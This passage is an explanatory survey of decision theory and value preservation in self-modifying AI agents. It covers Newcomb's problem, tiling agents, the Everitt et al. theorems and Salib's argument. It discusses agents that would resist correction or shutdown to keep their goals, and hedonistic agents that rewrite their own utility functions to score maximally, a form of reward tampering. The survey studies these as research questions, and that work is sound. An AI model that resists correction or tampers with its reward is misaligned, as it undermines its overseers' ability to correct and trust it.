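Even if every agent sought resources, each would want them controlled by an agent that shared its values. Suppose the paperclip agent in the doubling model could give its one unit to a staple agent that knows how to triple it each period. After ten periods there would be 59,049 units instead of 1,024. An agent that only wanted as many resources as possible to exist would hand the unit over, but the paperclip agent would refuse because all 59,049 units would become staples. Competition might still favour agents that came to want a means for its own sake, but that process would be separate from an agent working out what its present values require.

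In Tarsney's framework, agents with different goals may all accept large risks to gain absolute power. An agent that gains it, however, can then bring about the outcome it likes best, whether that is a world full of paperclips or one full of staples.

Another argument for a common aim starts from uncertainty. One suggestion in the forum discussion *Terminal goal vs Intelligence* is that an agent may later discover what is worth pursuing, so for now it should choose whatever leaves it most free to change its decision. This resembles Gallow's bias towards having more choices later. But an agent needs some reason to care about the discovery. One reply describes an agent that makes cups until 2025 and paperclips from then on. One can describe it as having a single unchanging goal, to make cups until 2025 and then paperclips. If nobody told it about the change in advance, its goal could have been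 to make whatever it was told to make.

An agent with that last goal has good reason to keep its options open, since it may need to make cups, paperclips or something else. An agent that wants only paperclips gains nothing from being free to make cups later, unless cups would lead to more paperclips. How much an agent gains from flexibility therefore depends on the terminal value it already has.

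## What does self-modification settle about how an agent decides?

An agent's choices depend on its terminal values and also on its decision theory, a rule for choosing acts given what it believes and wants. Self-modification can change that rule too. Sally, the satisficer in the game show, rewrote her rule and went on counting paperclips. Causal decision theory has many more defenders than satisficing, but Yudkowsky, Soares and the philosopher Benjamin Levinstein have criticised it. Some of this work shows that an agent following causal decision theory would sometimes rewrite itself to stop following it.

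### Newcomb's problem

In Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, an agent can take two boxes or only one of them. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor who has been right 99% of the time has already put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she predicted that the agent would take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) use the problem in *Functional Decision Theory* to compare three decision theories.

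Agents that take only the opaque box find the million in it 99% of the time, so they get 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 on average. Agents that take both get $1,000 when the predictor is right and $1,001,000 when she is wrong, which averages 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000. (Here and below, a dollar stands for one unit of utility.)

Under causal decision theory, an agent chooses the act with the best effects. The predictor has left, so nothing the agent does now can change what is in the opaque box. Whether that box is full or empty, taking both boxes yields $1,000 more, so a causal agent takes both. Under evidential decision theory, an agent chooses the act that would be the best news. If the agent learned that it was going to leave the $1,000 behind, it could be almost certain that the opaque box was full, so an evidential agent takes only the opaque box.

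Functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares proposed, also leads an agent to take one box, but for a different reason. According to *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where both men worked, a functional agent chooses the output of its decision algorithm "that has the best effects across all instances of that algorithm". The predictor made her forecast by modelling the agent's reasoning, so in effect the same procedure has run twice. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and the model to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe, which give the same answer to the same sum. If the agent's procedure output "one box", the model would have done so too, and the box would almost certainly be full.

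Suppose a causal agent can rewrite its own code before the predictor examines it. Because the rewrite would affect the prediction, the agent expects $990,000 if it becomes an agent that takes one box and $11,000 if it stays as it is, so it makes the change. If it can rewrite itself only after the predictor has left, it declines, because the change could then only lose it $1,000. Causal decision theory is therefore not reflectively consistent in this situation, since before the prediction a causal agent would not approve a causal successor. The agent values money the same way before and after the rewrite.

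### What a causal agent turns into

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) explains why a causal agent wouldn't keep rewriting itself until it became a functional one. In one of its examples, an agent plays a game against an exact copy of itself. If both cooperate, each gets 2. If both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Before the copying, a causal agent expects to get 1 if it stays as it is and 2 if it rewrites itself to cooperate, so it rewrites itself. After the copying, it treats the copy's choice as something it can't affect. Defecting then looks better by 1 whatever the copy does, so the agent turns down the rewrite it would have chosen earlier.

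The result therefore depends on when the agent can first rewrite itself. Suppose a predictor scans an agent's code on Tuesday and the agent faces Newcomb's two boxes on Friday. A causal agent that rewrites itself on Monday will take one box. A causal agent that can't rewrite itself until Wednesday will prepare itself for future predictors, but it will still take both boxes on Friday because the scan has already happened. Afterwards, neither agent has a reason to adopt the other's rule. So even among decision theories, self-modification doesn't lead every agent to the same one.

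Soares and Fallenstein show that this could be expensive. A researcher steals an agent's original code and prepares a virus that would cost him and the agent $150 million each unless the agent pays him $100 million. He will release the virus only if he is confident that the agent will pay. The agent can rewrite itself after the theft but before the researcher decides. If it were the kind of agent that would now rewrite itself to refuse, the researcher could work this out from the stolen code and would leave it alone. But a causal agent regards his prediction from the old code as beyond its control. It expects that refusing would only raise its loss from $100 million to $150 million, so it declines the rewrite. Under some causal models, it would even pay $49 million to avoid being changed.

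Soares and Fallenstein use "drift" here to mean a change in what they call the optimization target, which combines the agent's preferences with its method of working out what would happen if it acted differently. They say explicitly that the preferences stay the same, so the agent's terminal values do not change.

Evidential agents can have reasons to rewrite themselves too. In another of their examples, an agent thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher who knows whether there is a scandal, and can predict the agent perfectly, will ask it for $100 million if there is no scandal and the agent would pay, or if there is a scandal and the agent would refuse. If the request arrives, an evidential agent pays, because paying would be evidence that there is no scandal. But an agent disposed to pay loses $100.2 million on average, while one disposed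 to refuse loses only $0.6 million. So before any request arrives, an evidential agent has good reason to rewrite itself to refuse. A functional agent needs no rewrite, because it sees that its answer affects whether it gets the request but not whether there is a scandal.

### Death in Damascus

Defenders of causal decision theory can reply that Newcomb's problem rewards irrational people. Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, accept that opinion on the problem is too divided to settle the dispute, and argue from cases they find clearer. In one, Death tells an agent in Damascus that he is coming for it tomorrow. The agent can stay, or pay $1 to flee to Aleppo, and it values its life at $1,000. Death chose a city yesterday by predicting perfectly where the agent would be, and he can't change his choice. The agent dies if it is in the city Death chose.

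Suppose a causal agent starts out 90% sure that it will stay in Damascus. It then thinks Death is 90% likely to be there, so staying is worth 0.1 × $1,000 = $100 and fleeing is worth 0.9 × $1,000 − $1 = $899. The agent therefore leans towards fleeing. But as it becomes surer that it will flee, it thinks Death is more likely to be in Aleppo, and staying looks better. According to the philosopher James Joyce, deliberation should end when the two options look equally good, which happens when the agent is 50.05% sure of staying. It may then do either, so it sometimes pays a dollar to flee and still dies.

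A functional agent treats Death's prediction as depending on the result of its own deliberation. If it decided to flee, Death would be in Aleppo, and the agent would lose its life and a dollar. If it decided to stay, it would lose only its life, so it stays.

In a variant by the philosopher Arif Ahmed, more than a dollar is at stake. Fleeing is now free, and for $1 the agent can buy a random coin whose fall Death can't predict. If it picks a city by tossing the coin, it has an even chance of surviving, worth $499 after the price of the coin. Without the coin it is certain to die. Yet on the versions of causal decision theory that Levinstein and Soares consider, the agent doesn't buy the coin. It treats Death's location as fixed, so at least one of the two cities always looks worth $500 or more, which is more than the coin.

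Both cases concern a single choice by an agent whose program doesn't change. Neither the conference paper by Soares and Levinstein (2017) nor the journal manuscript of *Cheating Death in Damascus* discusses self-modification or value drift. Both use "unstable" to describe problems in which an agent wavers while making one decision. In the manuscript's slogan, "Intervene on your algorithm, not on your action", the intervention is imaginary. The agent considers what would happen if its procedure gave a different answer, but it doesn't change its code. According to a note, an agent uses functional decision theory to choose its actions, not its algorithm.

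Levinstein and Soares also take the agent's utility function as given, so their argument doesn't address whether that function would last. The claim that causal agents would rewrite themselves appears instead in the papers by Soares and Fallenstein and by Yudkowsky and Soares, and it concerns how those agents choose.

### Trusting a successor

An agent needs some reason to trust a successor before building it. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) studies agents that approve the construction of other agents very like themselves, with similar goals. Those agents build similar ones in turn, so the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. LessWrong's *tiling agents* explains that, in a purely logical setting, an agent can trust its successors if it can prove that whatever they conclude will be true.

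Suppose an agent acts only when it has proved, in a formal system *T*, that the act is safe. It wants to build a successor that follows the same rule. It can't check all the successor's proofs beforehand, because a more capable successor will find proofs that the agent hasn't thought of. So it needs a general guarantee that if the successor proves in *T* that an act is safe, the act really is safe.

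Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, rules this guarantee out. If *T* includes basic arithmetic and can prove "if *T* proves *S*, then *S* is true" for some statement *S*, then it can already prove *S*. So if *T* could provide the guarantee for every act, it could prove that every act is safe, including acts that it can also prove to be dangerous, and it would be inconsistent. If *T* is consistent, it can provide the guarantee only for acts that it can already prove safe, which doesn't help with conclusions that the agent has yet to reach.

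The agent can still trust a successor that uses a weaker system, if *T* can prove that the weaker system is sound. But that successor's own successor must then use a still weaker system. With a stack of a hundred systems, each able to prove the soundness only of those below it, the line could include at most a hundred agents, each with less mathematical power than the one before. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this difficulty the Löbian obstacle. It doesn't depend on the agent's goal. A paperclip agent of this kind can't approve an equally strong successor, even though the successor would have the same goal.

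Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways to avoid the obstacle, but they considered the underlying puzzles only partly solved. One method replaces a system's fixed place in the stack with an unspecified number, which falls by one whenever an agent vouches for its successor. Because the number has no definite value, the agent and its successor can use systems with the same wording. Making it easier for agents to trust their successors has its own dangers. In the procrastination paradox, each agent relies on the next to press a button, so no agent ever presses it.

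Another way round the obstacle is to reason with probabilities instead of proofs. Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning, and *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) builds on this to prove some basic results. The paper defines an agent as trusting a later self if, given the chance, it wouldn't prefer to modify that self. Trust is always relative to a particular set of possible modifications.

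These agents follow updateless decision theory, Wei Dai's forerunner of functional decision theory. An updateless agent does whatever it would have wanted to commit to before it learned what situation it was in. For example, a man who can perfectly predict what the agent will do tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, he asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, he gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid after heads. Before the toss, a commitment to pay is worth ½ × $100 − ½ × $10 = $45. An updateless agent pays after heads, but a causal agent refuses, so before the toss the causal agent has a reason to rewrite itself that the updateless agent lacks.

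The simplest theorem concerns an agent that chooses a whole policy at once, meaning what to do in every situation. For any policy that includes a rewrite, there is another that produces the same outward behaviour without one. Demski and colleagues assume that the world is "fair", meaning that only outward behaviour affects the agent's utility. The two policies then give the agent the same utility, so it never strictly prefers to rewrite itself. Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because an agent that has decided everything in advance never has to trust a later decision.

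An updateless agent that chooses one act at a time can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it gets $10 if it presses a green button on both of two occasions, $5 if it presses a red one both times, and nothing if it mixes them. If it expects to press red on the other occasion, it presses red on this one too, and it would gain from a rewrite that made it press green both times. Demski and colleagues, who describe their results as sketches, have to assume that the agent faces no traps of this kind to prove that it trusts itself. Their most realistic theorem also limits each rewrite to changing one response, and assumes that the agent can judge how good a future choice will be without knowing what it is. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move.

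Each of these theorems uses a single, fixed utility function. A rewrite changes what the agent does in some situation, and the agent compares the results using that function. The theorems therefore give conditions under which an agent would keep its way of choosing, but they don't establish whether it would keep its utility function.

### Why reflection can reject a rule without rejecting a value

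Suppose the boxes in Newcomb's problem hold wire instead of money. The transparent box holds enough for a thousand paperclips or staples, and the opaque box holds either enough for a million or nothing. Two agents use causal decision theory. One wants paperclips, the other wants staples, and each can rewrite itself before the prediction. Each could make itself take only the opaque box, or it could do that and also adopt the other agent's terminal value.

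| Proposed rewrite | Agent that wants paperclips | Agent that wants staples |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box instead of two | Expects 990,000 paperclips instead of 11,000, and accepts | Expects 990,000 staples instead of 11,000, and accepts |
| Take one box and adopt the other agent's value | Expects no paperclips instead of 990,000, and declines | Expects no staples instead of 990,000, and declines |

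The two agents agree that their decision theory is bad, but they still disagree about what to make. Each can find fault with the theory because it can judge the results by a separate standard, its utility function, which stays the same while it compares rules. An agent that considers replacing its utility function has no separate standard, and keeping the old function nearly always scores best by that function.

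An agent might also wish that it wanted something else. If that wish affects its choices, it is already part of what the agent values, as with Bostrom's agent that wants to become compassionate. Joyce, whom Yudkowsky and Soares quote, similarly separates what an agent values from how it decides. He writes that "decision theories should not be seen as offering competing theories of value", because they disagree only about the perspective from which to evaluate acts.

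An agent's utility function doesn't settle which rule it adopts, either. The agent has to use its present decision theory to estimate how much utility a new one would bring. That is why the causal agent that rewrote itself on Monday and the one that did so on Wednesday ended up with different rules, even though both wanted money. An agent can therefore reject causal decision theory on reflection without adopting functional decision theory.

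### Does a good rule have to endorse itself?

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that we should expect the correct decision theory to endorse its own use. If a theory advises agents to abandon it as soon as possible, they write, it isn't a strong candidate for the true theory of rational choice.

Some causal decision theorists, including Joyce and Simon Burgess, accept that causal agents would rewrite themselves and hold that this inconsistency over time is rational. Becoming an agent that takes one box has excellent effects before the prediction, but taking one box afterward only loses $1,000. These judgments are consistent because the agent can affect different things at the two times. On this view, it can be rational to make yourself act irrationally later if someone will pay you a million dollars for it. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the predictor doesn't reward any particular way of thinking,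 since she fills the box for anyone who will predictably take only that box.

That reply depends on which situations count as fair. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a predictor who rewards agents for following the rule "choose the act that comes first in the alphabet" and punishes all others. They use this example to show that one can always invent a problem that rewards a bad theory. But a functional agent that expected to meet this predictor would also have a reason to rewrite itself. *Why Reflective Stability is Important*, a forum post, mentions a similar environment, in which a powerful agent punishes any program that doesn't change its code according to a certain pattern. Demski and colleagues think that any theorem about self-trust must assume fairness, because otherwise the environment could punish agents for staying as they are. So there is no rule that an agent would keep in every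 possible world, and a defender of causal decision theory can say that Newcomb's problem is unfair too.

A bad rule can also pass the test. An agent that follows the alphabetical rule and has to choose between "keep my program" and "rewrite my program" will keep its program, because *k* comes before *r*. A commenter on the forum post gives a more realistic example, in which an AI's decision theory leads it to wrongly conclude that the theory is best.

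It is also hard to check how well functional decision theory does by its own test. A functional agent has to consider what would happen if a fixed mathematical function gave an output that it doesn't give, which is logically impossible. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that nobody has a satisfactory account of such reasoning and call this the theory's main drawback compared with causal decision theory. An academic who refereed their paper explains in *On Functional Decision Theory* why he thinks its account is wrong. He had recommended major revisions, but the journal rejected the paper.

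Stability under self-modification may be weak evidence for a decision theory, and it is even weaker evidence for a terminal value. A decision theory can fail the test by doing badly at getting what the agent wants, but an agent with almost any terminal value would choose to keep that value.

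## What must be assumed to prove that values are preserved?

The theorems about trusting a later self hold the agent's utility function fixed. Everitt and colleagues let the agent change it. They prove that the agent would keep serving its original function if it scores its options in a particular way and always chooses the best one.

### An agent that chooses its next utility function

At each step of the model, the agent acts and then observes something about the world. Each action combines an ordinary act, such as a chess move, with a choice of the utility function the agent will have at the next step. The agent can keep its current function or switch to any other at any step, which is again a worst-case assumption. In another version of the model, the agent instead chooses its next policy, meaning its whole plan for acting.

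A utility function in this model gives each step a score between 0 and 1, depending on what the agent has done and observed so far. Each step counts *d* times as much as the one before, where *d* is a discount factor less than 1. The highest possible total is therefore 1 + *d* + *d*² + …, which equals 1/(1 − *d*), or 10 if *d* is 0.9.

The paper's example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface and gets rewards for winning. Because of a bug in the interface, typing a certain command instead of a move changes the agent's utility function to one that always returns 1. Whether the agent types the command depends on how it adds up its future scores.

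### Three ways to score the future

Let *u*₁ be the function the agent has now, *u*₂ the one it will have at the next step, and so on. Let *h*₁, *h*₂, … be the history of acts and observations up to the end of each step. Everitt and colleagues compare three kinds of agent:

- A realistic agent scores every future step by its present function, and predicts that its later selves will act on whatever functions they then have.
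- An ignorant agent also scores every step by its present function, but predicts that its present plan will stay in force whatever it does to itself.
- A hedonistic agent scores each step by the function it will have by then.

Suppose each of them runs a paperclip factory that scores 0.6 per step by its current function, with *d* = 0.9. Each can keep that function or switch to the one that always returns 1. A successor with the new function would have no reason to make paperclips, so suppose it stops making them after the current step.

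| Agent | Expected sum that it maximizes | Score if it keeps its function | Score if it switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic | *u*₁(*h*₁) + *d* *u*₁(*h*₂) + *d*² *u*₁(*h*₃) + … | 6 | 0.6 |
| Ignorant | the same sum, with the present plan always in force | 6 | 6 |
| Hedonistic | *u*₂(*h*₁) + *d* *u*₃(*h*₂) + *d*² *u*₄(*h*₃) + … | 6 | 10 |

The realistic agent refuses to switch because it would get only one more step's worth of paperclips. The ignorant agent sees no difference between switching and not switching. The hedonistic agent switches because an idle factory will get the highest score under the new function.

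### What the theorems prove

The theorem about hedonistic agents generalises the last row of the table. No plan can beat switching to a function that always returns 1, since every step then gets the highest possible score. This holds whether the agent starts by wanting paperclips, staples or chess victories, so it looks like the attraction claim that agents of every kind move towards the same place.

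But the theorem doesn't single out one value. If the factory is going to stand idle, a utility function that gives 1 for each idle step scores just as well as one that gives 1 for everything. Everitt and colleagues warn that in the worst case a hedonistic agent would care only about surviving to enjoy its scores, but in milder cases it wouldn't mind being shut down. The theorem doesn't determine which would happen. As with wireheading, one can also say that the agent always wanted high scores, so its terminal value never changed. And a realistic agent would refuse to become hedonistic, because its successor would then stop pursuing paperclips.

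According to the theorem about ignorant agents, such an agent expects the same value whether or not it changes itself. It may therefore leave itself alone or wreck itself, depending on how it breaks the tie.

According to the main theorem, if a realistic agent starts with a policy that is best by *u*₁, every later version of it will also choose acts that are best by *u*₁. The proof goes one step at a time. Suppose that the present version chooses the best act by *u*₁ and that choosing an act includes choosing the next version. If the next version would choose a worse act after some observation, installing it would lower the expected total, and the present version would have installed a better one. So the next version also chooses the best act, and the same reasoning applies to the version after that.

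This reasoning requires the agent to give every possible observation some positive probability. If it gave an observation zero probability, it would lose nothing in expectation by installing a successor that behaved badly after that observation. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* therefore states that the result holds "almost surely", which allows exceptions of probability zero.

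An earlier proof in Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) reached a weaker conclusion. His agent also chooses an act together with the policy it will use next. Since its policy already picks the best such pair after every history, no other policy can do better, and the agent has no reason to replace it. Hibbard assumed that the agent changes only for a strict improvement, asking why it would "go to the effort to self-modify for no improvement", so he proved only that *some* best policy never modifies itself. Everitt and colleagues dropped this assumption and proved that *every* best policy of a realistic agent makes at most harmless changes. The difference matters for the ignorant agent, because one of its best policies is to leave itself alone, as in Hibbard's result, but it rates a policy that ruins it as equally good.

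Even the stronger theorem doesn't quite prove that the agent keeps its terminal value. Everitt and colleagues point out that any policy is the best one according to some utility function, namely the one that gives 1 whenever the latest act follows that policy. Suppose the paperclip agent adopted the function that rewards following its own best plan. Its successor would want to follow the plan for its own sake and wouldn't care about paperclips, but it would make exactly as many of them. The change loses nothing as measured by *u*₁, so the theorem allows it. The theorem guarantees only that the agent's successors will serve the old value in every situation they actually reach.

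### Agents that the proof leaves out

The theorem requires the agent to score the future by its present values, which the hedonistic agent doesn't do. Everitt and colleagues think this failure is a real danger for systems built around reinforcement learning, which trains a system to get as much reward as possible. If such a system simply tries to have a high score at each moment, it can succeed by changing how it keeps score.

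The agent must also foresee what a modification will do. The ignorant agent doesn't do this at all, but an agent that knows it can change itself could still misjudge the result. In the model, the agent always knows which function an action will install, and Everitt and colleagues call relaxing this assumption an important next step.

Such foresight may be hard to get. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015) argues that a system would need all of its memory to model itself, leaving no room to record what the model did. An agent also can't predict what it will think without thinking it first, and nobody knows how to test for intelligence above one's own level. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) considers a system that accepts a change to itself only after checking it, and relates the check to Rice's theorem, which rules out any general method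 for deciding whether an arbitrary program will behave in a given way. If the programs are unbounded, no checker can guarantee both reliability and progress in every case. A checker that rejects whatever it can't verify is safe but will turn down some real improvements. Both guarantees become possible if the system considers a finite list of changes and limits how long it tests each one, but its self-modification is then no longer unlimited.

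The proof must also assume that the utility function does not reward accepting a change. Everitt and colleagues note that designers might want one that does, because a realistic agent with a badly specified function would otherwise resist correction. Hudson's *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) shows how to convert nearly any goal into one that leads an agent to accept updates from its designers. In his example, an AI crosses a grid to reach a target. One tile on the way may trigger a shutdown request, and a button off the direct route disables such requests.

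Suppose the original goal assigns a value of 10 to going straight while refusing requests, 9 to going round by the button, and 6 to going straight while accepting requests. Hudson's new goal rewards each act as soon as the AI chooses it. The reward is the value the original goal would assign to the act if the AI refused all updates, plus a small bonus, say 0.5, if the AI actually accepts them.

| Choice | Worth by the original goal | Reward under the new goal |
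|---|---|---|
| Go straight, refuse requests | 10 | 10 |
| Go round by the button, accept requests | 9 | 9.5 |
| Go straight, accept requests | 6 | 10.5 |

The AI therefore goes straight and accepts. Because each reward depends only on the present choice, the AI has no reason to protect its goal for the sake of later rewards. It would let its designers replace the goal with any other, so they decide which value comes next. Hudson also designed the goal so that the AI has no incentive to rewrite itself on its own initiative. An agent can thus be willing to lose its values without tending towards any particular new ones.

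Other agents can also make the proof fail. Hibbard assumes that nothing in the environment can read or alter the agent's program. Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018), in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, mention an agent that changes its goals so that it always honours contracts, which makes others more willing to deal with it. Suppose a supplier who can read programs will sell wire on credit only to agents that value keeping their word for its own sake. If the credit would raise the paperclip agent's output from 1,000 to 1,500, even after paying the supplier, the agent would do better by its present value if it adopted the new one. The change it made would depend on what the supplier demanded.

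### What small errors of choice can do

The main theorem also assumes that the agent always picks the best available option. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* keeps the same model but drops this assumption. Its agent may begin with a plan that falls short of the best one by up to a small amount ε. In the worst case, the permitted loss then grows exponentially until the agent's successors achieve nothing that the original agent wanted.

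The reason is that discounting multiplies a loss at step *t* by *d*ᵗ⁻¹ when it is measured from the start, so a huge loss in the distant future can look tiny at the start. Measured at step *t*, the loss can be as large as ε/*d*ᵗ⁻¹, up to the maximum of 1/(1 − *d*).

For example, suppose that *d* is 0.9 and ε is 0.1, which is 1% of the maximum total of 10. A factory at full output scores 1 per step. The agent installs a line of successors that run the factory at full output for 44 steps, then leave it idle forever. Discounted to the first step, the lost output totals 0.9⁴⁴ × 10, or about 0.097, which is within the permitted error. But an agent at step 45 that still wanted paperclips as much as the first agent did would count the loss as 10 out of 10.

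A longer horizon delays the damage. If ε is again 1% of the maximum total, the loss can be complete by step 8 when *d* is 0.5, by step 45 when it is 0.9, and by step 460 when it is 0.99. These are worst cases, not forecasts, and the paper acknowledges that agents with random errors might behave differently. Knowing about its own weakness wouldn't necessarily help the agent, because its reasoning about the weakness would be subject to the same errors.

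Limited knowledge has a milder effect. Suppose an agent chooses perfectly, but its utility function differs from the one its designers intended by up to 0.01 per step. With *d* = 0.9, it can lose at most 2 × 0.01/(1 − 0.9) = 0.2 out of 10 by the designers' standard, and this limit doesn't grow with the number of steps. The agent accepts only changes that are at least as good by its slightly wrong function, so it passes the error on without adding to it. The same holds for slightly wrong beliefs about the world and for a slightly wrong discount factor. But the result assumes that the agent always knows which policy it is installing, so it doesn't cover an agent that misunderstands its own rewrites.

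### Why "unbounded" matters

Hibbard cautions that a real agent may make a mistake, or may fail to stop others from corrupting its program. Even a small risk of this at each change adds up over endless changes, so whether values are preserved depends on how quickly the risk falls.

The table describes a million hypothetical agents that all want paperclips and rewrite themselves many times. In the first row, an agent has a 1% chance of losing that value at each rewrite. In the second, the risk is 1% at the first rewrite, half of 1% at the second, a third of 1% at the third, and so on. In the last row, the risk starts at 1% and halves with each rewrite.

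| Risk at each change | Still want paperclips after 100 changes | After 1,000 changes | Forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1% | about 366,000 | about 43 | none |
| 1% divided by the number of the change | about 949,000 | about 928,000 | none |
| 1%, halving each time | about 980,000 | about 980,000 | about 980,000 |

When the risk halves with each change, the losses can't exceed 10,000 + 5,000 + 2,500 + … = 20,000, so at least 98% of the agents keep their value forever. In the second row, the risks add up to an infinite total, so every line of agents eventually loses the value, even though the row looks nearly as safe for the first thousand changes.

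A falling risk therefore isn't enough. Each agent's ability to check its successors would have to grow faster than the difficulty of checking them. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* suggests that the difficulty could grow faster instead, because a more complex system may need exponentially more intelligence to understand itself. The checks may also stop being valid. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) points out that if a system revises the procedure by which it picks its successors, any guarantee about the old procedure needs checking again. The paper considers it an open question whether such guarantees persist over long series of updates.

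The agents that lose their original value need not all acquire the same new one. A fault could leave one wanting staples and another wanting thumbtacks, and each would then try to preserve its new value as it had the old one.

### Would an agent that saw the risk stop improving itself?

An agent that understood these risks might decide not to modify itself. Salib (2024) argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that an AI has the same reason to fear a more capable successor as people have to fear a more capable AI. Self-improvement helps an agent achieve its goal only if the improved agent shares that goal, and Salib thinks an AI would find this about as hard to ensure as people do.

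He imagines an AI that is rewarded during training for making paper clips. It earns the rewards by bending metal, and comes to value bending metal into that shape for its own sake. It then trains a more capable successor with the same rewards. The successor discovers that casting clips is more efficient, and comes to value casting. The successor is an improvement as measured by the rewards, but a disaster by the first AI's values, because it will use up the metal on casting.

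The first AI can't easily copy its real value into the successor, because that value is spread over billions of parameters that nobody knows how to interpret. It could copy its whole program instead, but if it values the metal that it bends *itself*, the copy will be a rival. Running the same program on faster hardware is less risky, though Salib thinks that even this could give the AI new priorities.

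Salib's argument depends on the case for value preservation, since an agent that didn't care what its successor wanted would have no reason to avoid modifying itself. But other considerations can outweigh that reason. Suppose each rewrite raises the paperclip agent's output by a fifth and has a 1% chance of leaving a successor that makes none. Each rewrite then multiplies expected output by 0.99 × 1.2 = 1.188, so the agent always accepts another. After a hundred rewrites, its expected output is about 30 million times what it was, but the chance that it still wants paperclips is 37%. If it goes on forever, it will almost certainly stop wanting paperclips, even though each rewrite was the right choice by its original value.

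The result changes if the agent's score has a maximum. Suppose the maximum is 1, the agent now scores 0.5, and it would score 0 if it lost its value. Its expected score after a series of rewrites can't exceed the probability that its value survives them all, so it will reject any series that gives its value less than a 50% chance of surviving. If each rewrite carries a 1% risk of losing the value, the agent will accept at most 68. It will then stop, as Salib would expect, unless it finds a safer method.

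So an agent can expect to change itself forever and still keep its value only if the risks shrink fast enough.

When an agent stops modifying itself may depend on the order in which it acquires its abilities. Salib thinks it is easiest for an AI to recognise the danger, harder for it to improve itself, and hardest for it to secure a successor's values. He therefore predicts that AI progress would level off at roughly human ability until someone solved the last problem, at least if the decision were left to the AIs. He allows that people might continue anyway. But an agent that could improve itself before it recognised the danger would first make some changes without protecting its values. It would then begin to protect whatever value those changes had left it with.

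## Is it irrational for an agent to give up its values?

Salib's AI avoids building a successor with different values because the result would be bad by its current values. The proofs of preservation rely on the same judgment. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that an agent can disregard that judgment without being irrational. They accept that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it, but deny that rationality requires the agent to keep it.

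### The timing problem

The argument depends on distinguishing two kinds of rationality. An agent is means-rational if it adopts suitable means to its ends, which is how the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) defines instrumental rationality. Someone who wants to catch an early train but doesn't set an alarm falls short of this. An agent is ends-rational if it chooses its ends on the basis of reasons, as someone does when they ask whether the train journey is worth making.

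An ends-rational agent could easily find a reason to change its ends. But the usual argument for value preservation is supposed to cover every kind of agent, including one that wants paperclips and never asks why, so it can rest only on means-rationality. Southan and colleagues think that this is not enough. An agent is means-irrational when it fails to take a required means to a goal it has. Once it has dropped a goal, it no longer needs any means to it, so they conclude that dropping a goal never makes an agent means-irrational.

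Suppose Ronya's goal is to eat cake whenever someone offers it. On Monday night she decides to give up this goal, and on Tuesday she turns down a slice. We can count the results in three ways.

| Ronya's choice on Monday | Offers she refuses | Offers she refuses while eating cake is her goal | Slices she eats while eating cake is her goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the goal | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Give it up | 1 | 0 | 0 |

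Giving up the goal is worse than keeping it on the first count. Southan and colleagues use the second count, on which Ronya never fails at a goal of her own, because the goal is no longer hers when she fails to achieve it. On the third count, keeping the goal is again better. Their argument therefore works only if being rational means avoiding failures. An agent that tries to maximize its score can end up with a lower one by giving up a goal, even if it never fails at a goal it has.

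Some philosophers describe means-rationality as avoiding a combination of attitudes: intending an end, believing that one must intend some means to achieve it, and not intending the means. Someone who intends to swim in a race tomorrow, and knows she has to register online, is incoherent if she doesn't intend to register. She can fix this by deciding to register or by deciding not to race. If that is all means-rationality involves, it gives her no reason to prefer keeping the goal.

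### The delay objection

Critics answer with the case of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue, a job that takes two days. She knows that unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose the goal overnight and leave the wall unfinished. She paints all day but doesn't press the button. According to Southan and colleagues, Marian is not means-irrational on either day, because she works towards the goal while she has it and no longer has it when she stops.

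The critics reply that Marian is irrational when she decides, on the first day, not to press the button. She still wants the wall to be blue, and she knows it won't be unless she presses. Pressing the button is as necessary for that as buying paint. Southan and colleagues call this the delay objection, because the agent acts at one time and the harm to its goal comes later.

They agree that it is normally irrational for an agent to deprive itself of means it will later need. If Marian threw away her paint on the first evening, she would wake up wanting a blue wall and be unable to finish it. But they make an exception when the means is the goal itself. If she loses the goal, the wall stays unfinished, but she never has a goal that she is failing to achieve.

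The critics respond that this confuses failing to achieve a goal with being irrational about it. Someone can fail despite being perfectly rational, for example if an earthquake knocks the wall down, or succeed by luck despite being irrational. A person is means-irrational when she doesn't take a means she knows to be necessary for something she wants. Marian is means-irrational in this way on the first day, whatever she wants on the second.

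The reason for the exception also seems to excuse cases it shouldn't. Suppose a mother wants her children to have enough money after her death and knows they will get it only if she writes a will. If she doesn't write one, the failure comes when she is dead and has no goals, so she never fails at a goal she has at the time. Yet she has clearly neglected a means to her end. Southan and colleagues could say that a will is an ordinary means and that their exception covers only the goal itself. But they would then need a different reason for the exception, because the one they give also applies to the will.

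### What it is to have a goal

Some readers thought the argument applied only to very short-sighted agents, which have no reason to care what their successors do. Southan replied that short-sightedness is irrelevant, because the argument is about what rationality permits, not what any agent will do.

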